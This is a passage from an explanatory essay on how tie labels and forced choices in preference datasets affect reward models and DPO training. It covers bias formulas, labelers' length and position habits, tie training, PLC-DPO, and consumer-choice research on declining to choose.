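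The improvements still have to be modest, because a large enough one makes the pair comparable. If reasonable accuracy weights run from 0.5 to 0.7, the burn pair stays unranked until A's completeness score rises from 2 to above 3, at which point A wins at every weight in that range.

The same person also has to make all four comparisons. If half the labelers tie B with A and the other half tie B with A++, each pair's pooled tie rate is 50%, even though no labeler ties B with both.

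A labeler who passes all these checks might still be judging answers by a single score. People may need a larger difference in score to choose between dissimilar answers than between two versions of one answer, so the threshold t could be larger for B against A than for A+ against A. The test can rule out a single score with one fixed threshold, but it can't rule out vagueness, and neither can the simpler test with A+ alone.

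### What the formulas do when the test fails

Suppose labelers prefer A+ to A but tie both with B, and a developer trains a reward model on one label for each comparison. With Rao and Kupper's formula and a ν of 3, the best fit puts A+ about 0.9 above B and B about 0.9 above A. Reinforcement learning would then reward the assistant for writing B instead of A, and A+ instead of B, although the labelers supported neither ranking. The error is small if A+ is only slightly better than A. But if labelers still tie both with B when A+ is much better than A, the best fit is a compromise between the ties and the clear wins, and matches neither well.

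No published study appears to have run the two-step test on assistant responses. The closest is Chawla and colleagues' work on inconsistent choices by language models, but they didn't use assistant responses or edit any option to see whether a tie persisted. The test would be hard to run on existing preference datasets because they rarely contain two successive improvements of one response along with an unchanged competing response.

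The test would take four comparisons and two edited responses for each pair. Language models could do the labeling cheaply, but *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that they would do it poorly. It asked models to compare bundles of items whose ranking the stated preferences didn't settle, and offered "can't decide" as an answer. In 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, they chose the bundle with the highest-ranked single item and didn't mention that they had assumed this rule. A model that judged the burn answers this way would pick a winner on whichever quality it put first, so a developer would see no ties to test.

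## What forced choices do to reward models

Tie-aware formulas need tie labels, but most preference datasets have none because labelers had to pick a winner even when they had no preference. The effect of these forced picks on a reward model depends on how the labelers made them. Random picks shrink the reward gaps the model learns, while picks that follow a habit, such as favoring the longer answer, teach the model that habit as if it were a real preference.

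### When labelers pick at random

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* assumes that labelers' judgments follow Rao and Kupper's formula and that a labeler who would have called a tie picks each response with equal probability.

If the true reward gap is 1 in A's favor and ν is 3, the formula gives 47.5% for A, 10.9% for B and 41.5% ties. Without a tie option, the ties split evenly, so A gets 68.3% of the labels and B gets 31.7%. A Bradley-Terry model fits those shares with a gap of ln(68.3/31.7), or 0.77, which understates the true gap by nearly a quarter.

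The paper's theorem gives the learned gap for any true gap d:

learned gap = d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The second term is the bias. Its sign is always opposite to d's, so the learned gap is always too close to 0. The size of the bias can't exceed ln[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 when ν is 3.

Discarding ties has the opposite effect. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO on only those pairs that labelers had marked "better" or "significantly better". The table compares the two approaches under Rao and Kupper's formula with ν = 3.

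| True gap | Learned gap, ties split at random | Learned gap, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 3.98 |

Random picks do limited harm. They shrink the gap between the scores the reward model learns to give the two responses, but with enough data it still scores the better one higher. Smaller gaps mean that reinforcement learning moves the assistant less from its starting point, and a developer could offset most of that by lowering the penalty for moving.

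The theorem also treats each pair separately, although the reward gap between the first and third of three responses must equal the sum of the two gaps between neighbors. If the true scores are 2, 1 and 0, the theorem gives a gap of 0.77 for each neighboring pair, for a total of 1.54, but a gap of 1.61 between the first and third. No set of rewards fits all three pairs exactly, so the theorem is an approximation when a dataset compares more than two responses to a prompt.

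### Correcting the gap

Because the learned gap always rises with the true one, a developer can solve the equation for the true gap. If ν is 3, a learned gap of 0.77 implies a true gap of 1. But the developer has to guess ν, because a dataset of forced choices contains no ties to count.

The paper applies the correction during training. For each pair, it solves the equation using the reward model's current gap, then subtracts the bias from that gap before computing the loss. As described, the correction seems to have the wrong sign. The bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it makes the gap look larger than it is, and training stops widening it too early. In the worked case, the model would settle at a gap of about 0.58, whereas adding the bias would give 1. The paper compares its method to Meta's margin loss, which shifts the gap in the same direction as adding the bias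 would, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

The researchers tried the correction on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A model with 160 million parameters predicted 53.3% of the test preferences with ordinary DPO and 60.4% with the correction at a ν of 5. This gain is hard to interpret because the baseline did little better than guessing. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen, excluding ties.

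The last experiment used the tie labels from Llama and Qwen. The researchers trained one assistant with ordinary DPO and another with a tie-aware loss, and varied the share of ties in the data. The tie-aware assistant won more often as that share rose, and it clearly beat the other when every pair was a tie.

DPO training starts with a score gap of 0 on every pair, and at that gap the tie-aware loss doesn't push the scores in either direction. An assistant trained only on ties should therefore be identical to the starting model. If so, two language models acting as judges preferred the starting model to one trained with ordinary DPO on near-tied pairs.

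### When labelers fall back on a habit

Suppose labelers have no preference between two responses but pick the longer one 80% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favor of the longer one. A habit like this can produce a larger gap than a 73% majority for answer A.

In a real dataset, labelers would have a preference on some pairs and choose by length on the rest. In the next table, ν is again 3 and the shorter response is assumed to be truly better. A negative number means the reward model scores the longer response higher.

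| True lead of the shorter response | Learned lead, ties split at random | Learned lead, 80% of ties go to the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.12 |

With a true lead of 0.5, the habit reverses the ranking, which random picks can't do.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, as Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove for a simplified version of DPO. They call a feature spurious if it predicts labels in the training data without making a response better. In the simplest case, with one such feature, no link to quality and gaps that stay small, the learned gap per unit of the feature is

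2 × (average difference between chosen and rejected) / (average squared difference).

Suppose the length difference is +1 when the chosen response is longer and −1 when it is shorter. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, the average difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the average squared difference is 1, so the formula gives 1.2. The exact answer is 1.39. Neither value depends on the number of pairs.

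A feature can also pick up credit from a real quality that it accompanies, as length may from completeness.

The evidence about what labelers rely on when forced to choose is mostly indirect. *PLC-DPO* lists length and confident wording among the superficial cues that affect preference labels. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive responses. In NVIDIA's 2025 data, preferred responses tended to be longer even though the guidelines told labelers to break ties in favor of the shorter one.

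The order in which responses appear may also affect which one annotators choose. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments about aesthetic quality, option A's share of wins ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators. If the order was random, every annotator leaned toward A.

None of this evidence distinguishes tied pairs from the rest, since people may prefer longer answers in every pair. To test this directly, researchers could ask labelers whether two responses are tied, make them choose one anyway, and count how often they choose the longer one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* describes asking about ties and then forcing a choice, but only to set up its theorem.

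Guidelines can formalize labelers' habit of breaking ties on surface qualities. In their study of reasoning problems, Sun and colleagues told labelers to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied, but also let them call a tie. With a forced choice, the same rule would let surface qualities decide every pair that was equal in substance.

### Random labels as a remedy

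Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training. The developer collects pairs of equally good responses, picks a winner in each pair at random, and adds the pairs to the training data without changing the loss.

Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers 1 point higher. A random label is equally likely to widen the gap with a strength of 0.27 or narrow it with a strength of 0.73, so on average it narrows the gap with a strength of 0.23. In the length illustration, adding one randomly labeled pair for every existing pair lowers the share of labels favoring the longer answer from 80% to 65%, which reduces the learned gap from 1.39 to 0.62.

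Random labels shrink the gap between the two responses' reward scores here for the same reason as in the bias theorem. Some of the lost gap reflected real quality if one response is slightly better, but if the two are equally good, the labels shrink only irrelevant differences.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own account, describes an experiment in which a small Llama model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with quality. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed. "Informative" ties were pairs of hotels that differed a lot in the irrelevant details.

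| Training data | Link intact | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more training data, but that can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy with the link reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 clear preferences. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%. These tasks were synthetic, and the researchers knew which options were nearly tied. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how well it would work on ties marked by labelers.

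Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that training on a tie has no effect if the reward model already scores the two responses equally. They suggest ranking candidate ties by the gap between the model's two scores and training on the ties with the largest gaps. In their experiments, this reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on a larger random selection of ties did.

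Tie training is risky for differently flawed pairs because it treats the differences between the responses as irrelevant. If labelers call the burn answers a tie, random labels push a reward model that weighs accuracy and completeness toward an accuracy weight of 0.6, where the two answers score the same. If labelers also tie a second pair, in which one answer leads by 1 point on accuracy and the other by 2 on completeness, those answers score the same at an accuracy weight of two thirds rather than 0.6.

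Someone who finds both pairs incomparable can reasonably call both ties. A weighted sum can score both as ties only if it gives accuracy and completeness no weight. Pairs with clear winners would keep a reward model from disregarding both qualities completely, but random labels on incomparable pairs would still tend to weaken its preference for qualities that matter.

### Finding ties in data that has none

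A developer with an existing dataset of forced choices could try to work out which labels hide a tie. *PLC-DPO* does this during training. For each pair, it takes the current DPO reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses and standardizes it with a running average and standard deviation. Call the result z. The method then divides the pair among three states, with weights proportional to

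clean: e^z, flipped: e^(−z), tie: e^(−|z|),

leaving out some adjustable constants. The clean part gets the ordinary DPO loss, the flipped part gets the same loss with the winner and loser swapped, and the tie part gets a loss that pulls the gap toward 0. If z is 2, the label is about 96% clean. If z is −2, it is about 96% flipped, because the assistant in training strongly disagrees with it.

The researchers tested the method on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with a reward model as the judge. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the best of five rival methods won 55.5%. On the original UltraFeedback labels, it led the closest rival by only about one percentage point (60.7% to 59.6%).

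The method did better in the test with added equal-score pairs. As the share of these pairs rose from 0% to 30%, its win rate over DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. The competing method RE-PO reached 51.6% at the 30% share.

The tie state doesn't seem to be the main reason for the method's gains. Removing it lowered the average win rate in one set of tests from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%. On MultiPref, the average weight on the tie state was 0.08 for pairs with unanimous labels and only 0.10 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The method also falls back on ordinary DPO when no state clearly has the largest weight. With the constants left out, this includes pairs with a z of 0, which look most like ties.

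The added ties had random winners, which is the easier case for the method. If labelers consistently settle ties by picking the longer response, the assistant learns to favor length, its reward gaps agree with the labels, and the method marks those labels as clean. The paper acknowledges a related weakness, that the gaps can mislead when the assistant and its reference model share the same errors. If the assistant has learned to favor complete answers, the method could also mistake a careful label for A over the more complete B for an error and reverse it.

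*When Labelers Stay Silent*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes letting labelers report ties instead of guessing afterward which pairs were tied. It argues that the difference between two responses is often too small for a labeler to detect, even in standard benchmarks. The method sorts tied pairs into "both good" and "both bad" and uses new training objectives to learn from them. The paper also claims that small language models that can report ties provide better supervision than large models or human experts who have to choose.

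If that holds up, a developer could save a lot of money on labeling. But the claim compares a small labeler that is allowed to call ties with a stronger one that isn't, so it gives no reason to think a small labeler would beat a large one that could also call ties. The explanation also fits only one kind of tie. A labeler who knows that ice harms a burn and has noticed what A leaves out can easily detect both faults. Sorting could still help here, since a "both bad" label would keep the pair from counting as two good answers.

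That distinction also matters when hard pairs are used for fine-tuning. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs with small reward gaps can destabilize preference training, but a model can still learn from them through supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches the assistant to imitate a response, so this makes more sense for two good answers than for the burn pair.

### What shoppers do when they can decline

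Consumer researchers have studied both forced choices and choices people can defer for decades. In seven studies, *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) found that people deferred more often when the options were close in overall attractiveness. Making the same options seem more similar also changed how often people deferred. The results didn't fit the idea that people defer because a tradeoff is difficult.

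This supports the assumption behind Rao and Kupper's formula, that people decline to choose when the gap is small. It also suggests that labelers might not use a tie button for many pairs like the burn answers, which are hard because of the tradeoff. But unlike a labeler who calls a tie, a shopper who defers can keep looking for something better.

In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that letting people choose nothing reduced the relative share of compromise options and of options that were average on every attribute. People who have to choose may therefore settle on the safe middle option, which is another habit a reward model could learn. So labelers forced to choose between a mediocre answer and an excellent one with a single bad error might favor the mediocre answer.

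Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that the mere presence of a no-choice option changes how people decide. Adding a tie button could therefore change labels even on pairs where labelers still pick a winner. If a developer adds one partway through a project, the old and new labels may not be interchangeable.

### Whether to offer a tie button

The main argument for forcing a choice is that a tie option encourages annotators to stop looking for differences. NVIDIA gave this reason for leaving it out. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* offers some support. Its annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But the annotators who called the most ties may also have been less skilled, in which case removing the option wouldn't have improved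 their judgments.

Weak preferences can also carry information. If 55% of labelers lean slightly toward one response, enough forced choices will reveal it. *SAM Audio* (2025) reports that evaluators rating pairs of audio clips agreed more when a preference question broke ties, and that score differences grew by about 0.15 points per item. This suggests that people often have a real preference even when they give equal scores, though shared habits would also raise agreement.

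Rao and Kupper's formula allows a rough comparison of the two designs. Suppose two responses are equally good, ν is 3, and a developer wants to estimate the gap between them with a given precision. The table shows how many labels the developer needs, scaled so that the figure for careful labelers with a tie button is 100. Careless labelers press "tie" when that button is available and otherwise pick a response at random.

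| Labeling design | All labels careful | A quarter of labels careless |
|---|---|---|
| Tie button, with a tie-aware formula | 100 | 133 |
| Forced choice, labelers follow a real leaning | 113 | 200 |
| Forced choice, labelers break ties at random | 200 | 356 |

The tie button does slightly better even when every weak preference is real, because a tie shows that the labeler saw only a small difference. Carelessness makes forced choices worse, since a random click looks like a real preference, unlike an unneeded tie. Forcing a choice is better only if it makes people read more carefully. In this example, it would have to cut the careless share from 25% to about 8%, and labelers' choices would have to reflect real leanings.

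Forcing a choice therefore makes most sense when the responses differ mainly on one quality, labelers are attentive, and the developer collects many labels per pair and can check that labelers don't just favor the longer answer. It could also suit a developer whose training method doesn't use ties. A tie button is better when each pair gets only one or two labels, or when labelers are likely to break ties on something the assistant could exploit, such as length. The researchers behind tie training also point out that irrelevant features are most likely to sway labelers when two responses are nearly equal. They advise developers to offer the button and keep the tied pairs.

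A tie button can also save labels. *Low-Cost Preference Judgment via Ties* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) showed that allowing ties greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank documents for a search engine, presumably by treating tied documents as a group. Grouping would be a mistake with differently flawed answers, because B can tie with both A and A+ even though A+ is better than A.

A developer who can't decide between forcing a choice and allowing ties could ask two questions. The labeler first says whether either response is better and, after a tie, which one they would pick if they had to. The first answer records the tie, and the second captures any weak leaning, so the developer can check whether it follows length or position. The extra question takes time, but only on tied pairs. Response times are easier to collect and give some clue to how strong a forced preference was,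 though *ResponseRank* warns that they are noisy. A labeler who spends five minutes on the burn pair may be torn between the answers or may be looking up whether ice is safe.
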